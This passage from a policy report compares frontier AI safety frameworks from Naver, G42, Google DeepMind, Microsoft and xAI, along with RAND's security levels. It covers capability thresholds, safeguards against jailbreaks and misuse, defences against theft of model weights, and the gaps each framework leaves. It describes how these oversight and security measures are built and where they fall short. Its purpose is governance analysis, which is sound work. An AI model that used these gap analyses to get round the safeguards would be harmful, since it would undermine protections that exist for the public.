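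Naver also applied the schedule to a different risk. Google's seven thresholds mostly concern people misusing a model, for example to build a biological weapon, and Google left AI systems that act against humans for a later version. Naver used the schedule only for loss of control, which it defines as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The phrase is in English even in the Korean text, so the drafters probably found it in an English source other than Google's framework, which doesn't contain it.

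The Korean version makes the choice harder to understand. In it, Naver writes that loss-of-control risk does not keep rising as systems perform better, but thinks it should keep checking because some people think the risk could appear once systems are advanced enough. Naver also defines misuse as a risk that exists however advanced the technology is. The English version omits both remarks. Google reasons almost the opposite way, arguing that a model becomes useful to an amateur attacker at some level of ability, so the company has to test again as ability grows.

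It isn't clear that the schedule applied to any of Naver's models. The framework divides AI into hyperscale, frontier and future systems. Frontier systems are the most capable ones that exist now or will exist soon, and for hyperscale systems the English table gives the evaluation cycle as "Non-existent". Naver doesn't assign HyperCLOVA X to any of the three categories, but the closing pages describe the company's own Korean language model as "hyperscale", and the Korean text uses the same word for the category and the model. Read literally, this would exempt Naver's main model from the quarterly assessments, though it may just be loose wording.

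### Naver's own parts

For misuse, Naver designed a matrix that has no counterpart in Google's framework. The matrix starts from a system's purpose, while Google's framework starts from a model's capabilities.

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Hold back until further safety measures are in place |
| **Special purpose** | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

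The lower right cell contains the firmest commitment in the document. Naver adds that such cases may exist "in theory". In a softer announcement published the same day, Naver says it will withhold any system that needs extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, until it has reduced the risks enough.

The English framework mistranslates the example of a special purpose. The Korean example is the development of biochemical substances, which a qualified laboratory might legitimately do, but the English version is "biochemical weaponization". Since the general rule for special uses is to admit only authorised users, the English text appears to allow those users to develop biochemical weapons.

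General-purpose chatbots are harder to handle, because a user can ask one for help with a special purpose. Naver's framework calls for blocking special-purpose abilities in general-purpose systems and holding back any system that needs more safeguards. Several departments are meant to decide together whether a system needs them, but the framework gives no criteria for that decision. A matter can then pass from the Future AI Center, a cross-departmental body, to a risk management working group, and then to the board's risk management committee, which makes the final decision. Naver could not have copied this structure from the first version of Google's framework, which had nothing like it.

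Much of the rest concerns local culture. Naver argues that developers should train and test models on data that suit the society where people will use them. It cites datasets it built with universities and other partners, and research that adapted benchmarks rooted in English-speaking culture to Korean conditions. In April 2024 it held a public challenge in which participants tried to get harmful answers from language models in seven areas, including bias, disinformation and illegal content. The announcement links this to "sovereign AI", AI that a country builds with its own infrastructure and data. Naver hoped to develop such systems with foreign governments and companies, so it had a commercial reason to present cultural fit as part of safety.

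The completed work that Naver describes is therefore mostly about biased, false or offensive answers. Naver describes no work on loss of control, the danger to which it attached Google's numbers.

As METR's count showed, Naver's framework has neither capability thresholds nor weight security. The lack of weight security undermines the matrix, because its main safeguards, controlling who may use a system and blocking some of what a general system will do, would not stop someone who had stolen the weights. Both gaps also fall short of the Seoul commitments, and if Naver was following a template, it omitted two of its main parts.

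### Version 2.0

Naver (2026) published *AI Safety Framework 2.0* on 7 July 2026. It refers to the earlier framework as "ASF Beta", a label that doesn't appear in the 2024 text. Naver dropped the three-month cycle and the sixfold rule, and the new framework sets no testing interval. Naver also removed the loss-of-control category and the "do not deploy" cell. It writes that it has refined the misuse risks from 2024, but it doesn't explain why it dropped loss of control. The framework still has no capability thresholds or provisions for weight security.

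Naver gives three reasons for the revision:

- **More AI in its services.** Under a strategy called On-Service AI, Naver is building AI into search, shopping and its other services. The same model can carry different risks in different services.
- **Several models at once.** In 2024 a service typically sent every request to one large language model. Services now often combine large and small models, some of them from outside the company, and the combination can create risks of its own.
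- **Law and policy.** South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

Lee reports that Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, told a forum in Seoul that the question had grown from making a single model safe to running services for tens of millions of people on many models. Naver doesn't mention it, but the second reason would have made the sixfold rule awkward to keep, because a company that builds a service on someone else's model often doesn't know how much compute went into training it.

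Dropping the numbers does not by itself show bad faith, since Google had also dropped the sixfold interval by then. But Google kept its capability thresholds and still tests new frontier models before release, whereas Naver's replacement starts from the service rather than the model.

Its first part is a risk taxonomy. Naver names three things to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination), which gives nine combinations. An AI-assisted biological attack and dangerous medical advice would presumably both come under members of society and physical safety, and the taxonomy doesn't distinguish harms by scale.

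The next part of the 2026 framework is an impact assessment matrix, clearly based on the 2024 matrix. It still separates special uses from general ones, but classifies them by their expected impact on people instead of their need for safeguards.

| Kind of service | Rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating afterwards |
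| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad use | Notable risk | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use | Low risk | Sets up suitable measures, then fixes problems after launch |

Naver's 2026 framework removed the part borrowed from Google and kept Naver's own matrix in a weaker form. In 2024, Naver said it would not deploy a system in the matrix's most dangerous cell, but the 2026 version calls for an impact assessment instead. Naver promises to determine whether each service meets its safety standards, but it doesn't publish the standards or commit to cancelling a service that fails.

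### The influence of Korean law

"Special domain" now has a legal meaning, covering the areas in which companies use High-Impact AI as the AI Basic Act defines it. According to the OECD (2026), Parliament merged 19 bills into the Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, six months after Naver's first framework. The Act sets transparency, safety and accountability duties for high-risk and generative AI. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the safety duties apply only to operators that meet specific criteria. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls the Act the world's first comprehensive national AI law but finds that it faces implementation problems.

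The law probably also shaped Naver's new promises to users, which have no equivalent in the 2024 framework. The company will tell users when a service uses generative AI and will clearly label output that they could mistake for real content.

The loss of the frontier tests is harder to attribute to the law. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists three kinds of AI that need particular care over compliance: generative AI, high-impact AI and large-scale advanced AI. Naver built its matrix around high-impact AI and its user notices around generative AI. It doesn't mention large-scale advanced AI, the category closest to the subject of the Seoul commitments. Naver says that the legal environment had changed, but doesn't claim that the Act required a new framework. It had an outside text to work from in both years, but named the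 source only in 2026.

### CHEC 2.0

In the new framework, a consultation process called CHEC 2.0 determines when a review takes place. Naver introduced the original CHEC in 2022 to check services against its ethics principles. In 2024, Naver quoted the attorney Park Woo Chul on the thinking behind CHEC. He warned that such principles can become "mere platitudes" if the people applying them don't understand how the work is done. The new version covers safety as well as ethics and runs from the planning of a service to evaluation after launch.

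Service teams carry out the reviews with guidance from the AI Safety Center, which is under the chief corporate responsibility officer and is supposed to remain independent of the teams. The board's risk management committee still makes the final decision. The division of labour is clearer than in 2024. Naver also plans regular progress reports and advice from independent experts. It told reporters that it had already used CHEC 2.0 on AI Tab, an AI search service launched in June 2026.

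Naver's 2026 framework promises "ongoing" evaluations after launch but doesn't specify how often. The 2024 framework was vague about what to measure, but it set a quarterly schedule, so an outsider could count how many assessments were due. Any system that Naver classed as frontier AI should have had eight in the time between the two frameworks.

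## G42's deployment levels and capability thresholds

G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi that builds AI models, including some for Arabic and Hindi. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. The framework has the same overall design as the first version of Google DeepMind's, with capability thresholds, one set of tiered safeguards against misuse and another against theft. G42 seems to have used neither of the two numbers that Naver took from Google DeepMind.

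Unlike Naver, G42 named the organisations that had helped it, crediting METR and SaferAI in its announcement of the framework with insights that "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies" (G42, 2025). G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) adds that the three worked on the text together after the Seoul summit. G42 therefore had two expert advisers and more than eight months to prepare its framework, whereas Naver published 27 days after the summit.

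### Two ladders

Google was the only one of the three early companies to keep its two kinds of safeguard on separate ladders. Anthropic put both into each AI Safety Level, and OpenAI graded risks instead of safeguards. A later framework with two parallel ladders therefore points towards Google. The details match less well:

| | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | G42, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for a threshold | Critical Capability Level | Frontier Capability Threshold |
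| Number of thresholds | Seven, in four domains | Two, in two domains |
| Deployment ladder | Levels 0 to 3 | Levels 1 to 4 |
| Security ladder | Levels 0 to 4 | Levels 1 to 4 |
| What sets one deployment level apart from the next | Mainly the steps the developer takes | Mainly the attackers the safeguards should withstand |
| Which threshold needs which level | Left to future work | Both need level 2 |
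| Timing of tests | Every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | "Throughout the model lifecycle" |

Both deployment scales have four levels, but they start at different numbers and their levels differ in content. G42 defines each level by its attacker, an approach closer to RAND's security levels, which also grade protection against theft by attacker.

G42 also went further than Google in connecting thresholds to safeguards. Under the rule quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), both thresholds require level 2 safeguards, and G42 will define a threshold that requires level 3 only once a model has reached one of them. Levels 3 and 4 of each scale are therefore described, but no threshold yet requires them.

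Anthropic had also postponed defining its upper tier, but it promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. G42's order is riskier because a single training run could produce a model far past the level 2 thresholds before G42 had decided what should trigger level 3.

### The biological threshold

G42 introduces its two thresholds, for biological security threats and cybersecurity threats, with nearly identical sentences. Each covers a model that "could facilitate" such threats, "necessitating strict, proactive measures". Read literally, the biological threshold would cover a model that only repeats what is in a biology textbook, so the fuller definitions that METR quotes matter more.

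The biological definition has two halves. A model reaches the threshold if it enables someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. It also reaches the threshold if it helps to design new biological weapons with "substantially greater potential for damage". Three earlier policies have the same two halves:

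| Framework | Help for the less skilled | Help with something new |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 ("high") | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course | An expert developing a new kind of threat |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A non-expert developing known threats | An expert with a PhD or more developing new threats |
| Magic, by August 2024 | A non-expert making a viable pandemic agent | An expert making a new biological threat |
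| G42, February 2025 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | New weapons with much greater potential for damage, whoever designs them |

The thresholds' shared form is weak evidence of copying, because nearly every developer used something similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that published thresholds are typically slight variations on the question of whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

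The word "introductory" is slightly stronger evidence of borrowing. Google wrote only of a "non-expert", while OpenAI's first framework gave an introductory biology course as its example, as METR's March 2025 comparison shows. OpenAI is therefore a likelier source than Google for this half of the threshold. But this evidence is a single word, and an introductory course is an obvious way to describe a beginner.

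G42 adds its own passage on biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, and used to design new molecules or organisms. It acknowledges that researchers have done less work on testing these tools than on testing chatbots, and calls it "critical" to develop measures for them over time. The topic suits G42, which describes its business as stretching from molecular biology to space exploration. The focus on design tools also explains why the second half of the threshold doesn't mention an expert, since such a tool could contribute most of the expertise itself. But G42 sets no separate threshold for these tools and gives no date for the measures.

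### The cyber threshold and what is missing

A model reaches the cyber threshold if it automates powerful offensive operations against "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Since that phrase covers every target, the threshold depends on the words "powerful" and "critical", and the definition gives no measure for either.

The word "automating" narrows the threshold more than G42 may have intended. Google had one cyber threshold for models that fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations and another for models that enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. A model that guided an amateur through an attack on a power grid would reach Google's second threshold but wouldn't clearly reach G42's, because a person would still be carrying out the attack.

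G42 also has no counterpart to three of Google's seven thresholds. One covers models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves, and the other two cover models that speed up or automate AI research. Google wrote that full automation could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach abilities more powerful than those in its other thresholds. G42 left out automated AI research even though one of the advisers was METR, whose own template reserves its strictest safeguards for that capability.

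G42's public descriptions of its thresholds are inconsistent. The February announcement and the October transparency report both list a third threshold, for "autonomous decision-making risks". But G42's web summary of the framework lists autonomous operation only as a "potential future addition", along with advanced manipulation.

### Testing by comparison

G42 first runs its model on inexpensive public and in-house benchmarks related to a dangerous ability. If the model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. G42 studies the model in depth only if these first tests can't rule out a dangerous ability.

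Suppose an outside model scores 60 on a biology benchmark, and thorough tests have shown that it is well below the biological threshold. If a G42 model scores 55 on the same benchmark, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too. G42 doesn't presume this of a model that scores 65, though that model may still be harmless.

This saves a smaller developer a lot of expensive work, but a model with a lower benchmark score can still be more useful to an attacker for a particular task. G42 also depends on other developers to test thoroughly and publish the results. As the leading models cross the thresholds, G42 has to compare its models with older or weaker ones.

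G42's rule resembles METR's template for companies behind the frontier, in which a developer runs light tests as long as its models stay below chosen benchmark scores. METR's advice is a plausible source for the rule, although the template uses fixed limits and G42 uses a reference model. Magic had a related rule by August 2024, with a trigger of 50% on a coding benchmark, and METR groups Magic and G42 together as companies that promise intensive testing only once their models approach frontier performance. G42 did not take the idea from Google, which planned to run its own early warning tests.

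For the in-depth tests, G42 promises to bring out a model's full abilities with better prompts, fine-tuning and tools, and to overcome its refusals. It says it "may" also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, but does not commit to it. This is a sensible local addition, since a model can refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language.

### The four deployment levels

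The deployment levels apply to products that G42 offers to people outside the company. They presume that nobody has broken into its development environment.

| Level | Models it is meant for | What the safeguards should withstand | Examples in G42's web summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal hazardous capabilities | No new requirement | Basic safeguards |
| 2 | Capabilities that need "focused monitoring" | A determined actor | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering, detection of unusual behaviour |
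| 3 | "Approaching significant capability thresholds" | Sophisticated attempts at misuse | Red-teaming, phased rollouts, adversarial testing |
| 4 | "High-stakes frontier models with critical functions" | Concerted attempts with state support | "Maximum safety protocols" |

**Level 1** requires foundational safeguards but no additional ones for catastrophic dangers. It corresponds roughly to Google's level 0, which consisted of ordinary safety training and filters.

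Level 2 matters most because it is the only level that either threshold triggers. At this level, even "a determined actor should not be able to reliably elicit CBRN weapons advice" or automate powerful cyberattacks. The same sentence also covers malware, misinformation campaigns, fraud material, and illicit video, text and images, along with the jailbreaks that someone might use to obtain them.

The additions cover common abuses but don't fit the rest of the framework. Neither threshold concerns fraud or misinformation, so a model that already wrote scam messages very well wouldn't need level 2 safeguards against them until it also became dangerous in biology or cyberattacks. Google had put general misuse at its lowest level, where safeguards apply to every model. G42's foundational safeguards may cover some of these abuses, but the level 1 description doesn't mention them.

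The reference to CBRN weapons is also broader than G42's thresholds, which cover biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Level 2 would therefore require a model to withhold advice on chemical weapons only if it had already reached the biological or cyber threshold. The main clause may come from a text written for a wider set of thresholds, with G42's list of abuses added to the end. This mismatch is much weaker evidence of borrowing than the stray Colombian schedule in the Canadian treaty, because CBRN is a standard abbreviation that a drafter could easily have used loosely.

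The word "reliably" allows for some failures but sets no limit on how many. Google's level 2 had a similar gap but a clearer procedure. The developer would set a robustness target, and a red team would check that the safeguards met it before release. In G42's web summary, red-teaming first appears at level 3, although G42 can't know whether a determined actor would succeed at level 2 unless someone skilled has tried.

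**Level 3** is for models "approaching" significant thresholds, but a model that has reached one of G42's two thresholds needs only level 2. This wording makes sense only if G42 means higher thresholds that it hasn't yet defined. Level 3's standard is also hard to distinguish from level 2's, because a determined actor may be sophisticated too.

**Level 4** should withstand jailbreaks and other misuse even when attackers make a concerted effort "with support from state programs". Google's top level was harder to meet because it aimed to rule out any access to the dangerous capability, but Google called it an open research problem. G42 gives no similar warning, though resisting a state's best hackers would also be extremely difficult. The description of the models has also shifted from how dangerous they are to how important their "critical functions" are.

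Google's first framework contains neither "even a determined actor" nor the phrase about state programs, so G42 didn't copy them from there. They may come from other work by the advisers, or G42's drafters may have written them. Anthropic also refers to "state programs" in one of its thresholds, but as users that a model might help build weapons. That wording may date from Anthropic's version of 31 March 2025, after G42 had published.

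Part of the explanation may be in G42's own security levels, which use a nearly identical phrase about state support to describe attempts to steal model weights. The phrase fits better there, since states are the best equipped to steal weights, so G42 may have written it for the security levels and reused it for jailbreaks.

### Google drops its ladder

Google DeepMind (2025) replaced its numbered deployment levels with a review process in version 2.0 of its framework, published on 4 February 2025, two days before G42 published its own deployment levels. Before a model's general release, a governance body must approve a safety case for each threshold the model has reached. Google kept its security levels and recommended one for each misuse threshold.

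Google explained that safeguards against misuse need repeated adjustment and depend on the capability in question. G42's level 2, however, sets the same standard for weapons advice, fraud and illicit images. A company might reasonably tolerate safeguards that occasionally miss a scam email, but not ones that occasionally miss instructions for making a pandemic virus.

G42 could not have redesigned its framework in two days, so the ladder is not a sign of carelessness. It is consistent with G42 having drafted from 2024 texts. A company that modelled its safeguards on the first version of Google's framework could find that Google had revised that framework before the company published its own.

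### When G42 would stop

According to METR, G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't achieve the deployment level the model needs, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't achieve the necessary security level. The difference makes sense because thieves can steal a model before its release, and the theft is worse if the model is more capable.

Google's first version draws the same distinction. Its aim was that no model would reach a Critical Capability Level without appropriate security, or be deployed at that level without appropriate deployment safeguards. But G42's rule uses "must" for both parts and lacks Google's option of running better tests instead of stopping.

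G42's wording on deployment, however, is looser than Google's. Google said it aimed not to deploy a model that was inadequately protected, whereas G42 promises only to "restrict" deployment, which could mean keeping the model inside the company or just selling it to fewer customers.

G42's rule on development was also firmer than the one Google adopted that week. In version 2.0, Google's response plan "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. G42's announcement is also softer than its framework. It says if a model approaches a threshold, G42 will add safeguards, modify the system's behaviour or limit deployment, but it doesn't mention pausing development.

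G42 did not necessarily take this rule from Google. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if security wasn't ready, and METR's template for companies behind the frontier includes a commitment to halt development for the same reason. Anyone who separates the danger of using a model from the danger of possessing it is likely to arrive at a similar rule.

### Copying or expert help

G42's framework resembles Google's in design. The passages on thresholds, safeguards and stopping that METR quotes from it contain no long run of Google's words, and they lack Google's sixfold interval, early warning tests and the term "Critical Capability Level". Direct copying would probably have left some of Google's sentences, numbers or invented terms. The similarity is what one would expect if advisers who knew the field had explained how such frameworks work and G42 had then written its own text.

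METR was well placed to do this, since it had already compared all three early policies and contributed expertise to Google's. Some of the similarity between Google's and G42's frameworks could therefore come from a shared adviser. G42's statement that the advisers helped with "risk mitigration strategies" supports this, since the phrase would naturally cover the ladders and perhaps the stopping rule.

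But expert help explains how the design reached G42 better than where it came from. The advisers knew Google's framework, and no other early policy had two separate ladders. G42 most likely borrowed the design from Google, probably with its advisers' help, and wrote most of the wording from scratch. However, METR or SaferAI might have recommended separate ladders even without Google's example, because the two kinds of safeguard address different dangers.

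G42 left out automated AI research, despite METR's concern about it, and added fraud and illicit media where they don't fit. These oddities suggest that people at G42 worked on the text themselves instead of leaving it all to the advisers, since a company filling in a template would more likely have produced a tidier document.

G42's governance also borrows little from Google, whose framework named no responsible committee in its first version. G42 set up a Frontier AI Governance Board led by Andrew Jackson, its chief responsible AI officer. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that housed its safety evaluation software. A board led by someone who also runs part of the business is not very independent, although G42 described its governance mechanisms as independent.

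SaferAI's part in the drafting also matters for later judgements of the framework. Stelling, Murray and their co-authors, who all worked at SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks in December 2025, including the one SaferAI had helped G42 write. They gave G42 25% for having an executive risk officer, because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail. They also criticised companies generally for postponing important details, since outsiders can't assess safeguards that a company has yet to specify. G42's framework is an example, as it lacks level 3 thresholds despite the expert advice G42 received.

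## RAND's security levels from one framework to the next

Borrowing is easier to trace in rules against theft than in rules against misuse, because Google and Magic both name RAND as a source. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and lists controls for each. Several other companies describe some of the same attackers as RAND without naming it. Companies that used the levels generally kept RAND's goals but dropped its controls.

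### Five kinds of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They divided attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each group. They generally assigned each control to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it guards against.

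| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
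| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

In confidential computing, the hardware protects data even while a processor is working on it. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

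RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable for the time being and expected companies to need help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

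SL3 is the most useful level for tracing borrowing. RAND grouped criminals and insiders at this level because defending against either costs about the same, even though the necessary controls only partly overlap. Someone sorting attackers from scratch could easily have separated a foreign ransomware gang from a disgruntled employee, so a framework that pairs criminals with insiders has probably drawn on RAND, directly or through another text.

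The companies also influenced RAND. RAND cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's first policies and says its levels align with them. It also thanks Vijay Bolina, whom Google thanks in its first framework. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, the list of attackers for ASL-3 includes criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, and RAND's examples for SL3 are nearly the same. But Anthropic had already promised protection against non-state attackers in 2023, so RAND may have learned from Anthropic first.

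### Google's changing scale

Google based the rough RAND equivalents in its first framework on RAND's 2023 interim paper, because the final report wasn't out. The last column here shows where similar controls appear in the final report.

| Google's level, May 2024 | Main measures | RAND level according to Google | Similar controls in RAND's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Multifactor authentication, secure software development, red-team tests | None given | SL1 to SL2 |
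| 1: Controlled access | Locked-down storage, limited access to the most valuable models | 3 | SL3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone, unless the business needs it | 3 to 4 | SL3 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | 4 | SL4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Confidential computing, dedicated hardware, generally no human access to weights | 5 | Mostly SL4 |

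Google's levels match their stated RAND equivalents fairly well except at the top. Google's level 4 relies on confidential computing, which RAND requires at SL4, and doesn't mention a completely isolated network. The interim paper may explain the difference, and Google says the levels correspond only "approximately".

In version 2.0, Google dropped this scale and recommended RAND's levels directly: SL2 for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate it. Google kept those levels in version 3.0 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, also at SL2.

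The change makes the numbers misleading, because "level 2" meant roughly RAND's level 3 or 4 in Google's 2024 framework but RAND's level 2 (SL2) in the next one. SL2's controls most closely match what Google had called the "status quo". Google had not yet assigned a level to any threshold, so it broke no promise, but SL2 was a modest standard for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties.

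Google justified SL2 by arguing that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and so are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it added that better automated defences might offset some of the harm and that stricter security slows innovation. The argument about resources depends on the thief and the user being the same person. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could leak them publicly. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

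These recommendations could soon have applied to a real model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered Google's early warning for a cyber threshold but did not reach the threshold. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on its safeguards.

Google presents its levels as recommendations for the whole field. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls security a collective-action problem, since one company's precautions achieve much less if its rivals don't take them too. This is reasonable, because securing one dangerous model doesn't help much if thieves can take an equally capable one from another company. But version 3.0 lets Google accept a lower level than it recommends, for example if its security matches that of similar models elsewhere. If every company adopted this rule, they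 could all comply while staying at the same low level.

In version 3.1, Google raised its recommended security level for misuse to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. These are essentially the attackers in RAND's SL3. Possible extra measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the change as a strengthening of SL2. The change does strengthen SL2, but level 2+ also looks like SL3 with some of the controls missing. RAND's main defences against insiders are reducing the number of people who can access the weights and requiring those who do to use software that hinders copying. Google mentions access management and hardened interfaces in general terms, but lists measures to prevent unilateral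 access only at level 3.

Google also seems to have left an old argument in place. For the CBRN threshold, version 3.1 repeats that the likely users pose little threat of theft "at the level of OC3 groups", RAND's name for the attackers in SL3. That was a reason to stop at level 2, and it makes less sense alongside a level that Google designed with such attackers in mind.

### Magic, METR, Microsoft and xAI

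Magic had cited RAND's final report by August 2024, within months of its publication. In the passage that METR quotes, Magic promises to adopt security measures based on RAND's recommendations once it sees evidence that its models are proficient in one of the dangerous areas it tracks. The measures would make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors, "and eventually state-level actors". These goals correspond to SL3 at first and at least SL4 later, but Magic doesn't name the levels or say when it would move from one to the other.

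METR's template for companies behind the frontier stays closest to RAND's definitions, which it cites in a footnote. Its rule for chemical and biological weapons matches SL3, and its rule for automated AI research matches SL5, one level above what Google recommends for a similar danger. A company that reached the automated research threshold could have to halt development for a long time under the template, because RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5.

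Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models against a familiar pair of attackers:

- **RAND, SL3:** "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats"
- **METR's template:** "most cybercrime organizations or insider threats"
- **Microsoft:** "most cybercrime groups and insider threats"

The pairing almost certainly originated with RAND. Microsoft may have taken it from METR, since both add the word "most", but this is weak evidence because RAND uses that word in its definitions of other levels. For critical-risk models, Microsoft promises its highest level of security without naming an attacker, and some of its sample controls resemble Google's from 2024.

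xAI makes a claim about the present instead of a conditional promise. According to METR, it says it has already implemented security sufficient to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". The nearest level is SL3, although xAI's "prevent" is stronger than RAND's "can likely thwart". An employee is also a non-state actor, so the claim should cover insiders, but the passage doesn't mention them. Nor does it give any controls that would let an outsider check the claim. The phrase is poor evidence of borrowing from RAND because the distinction between states and everyone else is an obvious one.

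xAI also says it guards against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, but any AI company has a commercial reason to worry about it.

### G42's four levels

G42 doesn't name RAND in its web summary or in the passages METR quotes, but its four Security Mitigation Levels follow the same principle as RAND's, with each level above the first describing the attackers it should stop. The attackers suggest different RAND levels from the sample controls.

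| G42's level | What it should stop | Sample controls in G42's summary | RAND level by attacker | RAND level by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary threats | None; potentially suitable for open release | None | None |
| 2 | Theft by any malicious person or organisation, including state-sponsored ones | Access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks | SL4 | About SL2 |
| 3 | Concerted attempts with support from state programs | Encryption, multi-party access controls, zero-trust architecture | SL4 or SL5 | About SL3 |
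| 4 | Concerted attempts with support from state programs | "Maximum security measures" | SL4 or SL5 | Impossible to tell |

Level 1 has no real RAND equivalent, because RAND excluded models whose weights don't need protecting, such as those with publicly released weights.

Both of G42's capability thresholds trigger its security level 2, which is surprisingly ambitious as worded. METR quotes G42 as saying that theft should be "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored organisations. Read literally, G42 promises roughly SL4 security for a model that could help make biological weapons, whereas Google had recommended SL2 two days earlier. But G42 calls level 2 "intermediate", and the controls in its summary would offer little protection against a state. The drafters may have listed attackers without considering what it would take to stop them all.

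At level 3, the summary adds controls that RAND also uses. Approval by more than one person belongs to RAND's SL3. Zero-trust architecture, in which a network checks every request even when it comes from inside, can't be matched to a level by name alone, because RAND asks for a stricter version of it at each of the first four levels.

Level 4's stated goal adds nothing to level 3's. Both call for security strong enough to resist concerted attempts with state support, and level 3 is broader because it covers "key algorithmic secrets" as well as weights. The top tier uses the word "maximum" but doesn't specify a stronger attacker.

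The most likely explanation is that G42 wanted something like RAND's SL4 and SL5 but lost the difference between them. States are the main attackers at both levels, but the levels differ in how high a priority a state gives to stealing the weights. SL4 should stop the operations that leading state hackers run routinely, and SL5 should stop the few to which the most capable states devote their best people and tools. G42 mentions state support at both levels but not priority, so its top two levels are the same.

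Algorithmic secrets also call for a different kind of protection from model weights, though G42 covered both in half a sentence. Weights can take up terabytes, so a company can limit how fast data leaves its servers and notice when someone tries to copy them, but an engineer can memorize a training method and leave with it. RAND's 2024 report left out algorithmic secrets. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate set of five security levels.

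### How the frameworks compare

The next table covers the versions METR compared in December 2025, plus METR's template and two other versions of Google's framework. Google gives the RAND equivalents for its own levels, except levels 0 and 2+. The rest are based on the attackers each text mentions, so they describe the security a company aims for, not how secure it is.

| Framework | Level or trigger | Nearest RAND level |
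|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | ASL-3 | SL3, plus untargeted attacks by states |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High | Unclear: lists practices but no attacker |
| Google, version 1.0 | Levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | SL1 to SL2, SL3, SL3 to SL4, SL4 and SL5 |
| Google, version 3.0 | Levels 2, 3 and 4 | SL2, SL3 and SL4 |
| Google, version 3.1 | Level 2+ (levels 3 and 4 as before) | Between SL2 and SL3 |
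| Magic | Proficiency in a dangerous area | SL3, "eventually" SL4 or higher |
| METR's template | Chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | SL3; SL5 |
| G42 | Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | None, SL4, SL4 to SL5 and SL4 to SL5 |
| Microsoft | High; critical | SL3; unclear |
| xAI | Security already in place | SL3 |
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical | Unclear: mainly limits who has access |
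| Amazon | Any critical threshold | Unclear: describes controls but no attacker |
| Cohere | Core controls for all systems | Unclear: lists types of attack, and insiders |
| Nvidia | Frontier capabilities before release | Unclear: limits access to essential staff |
| Naver | None | None |

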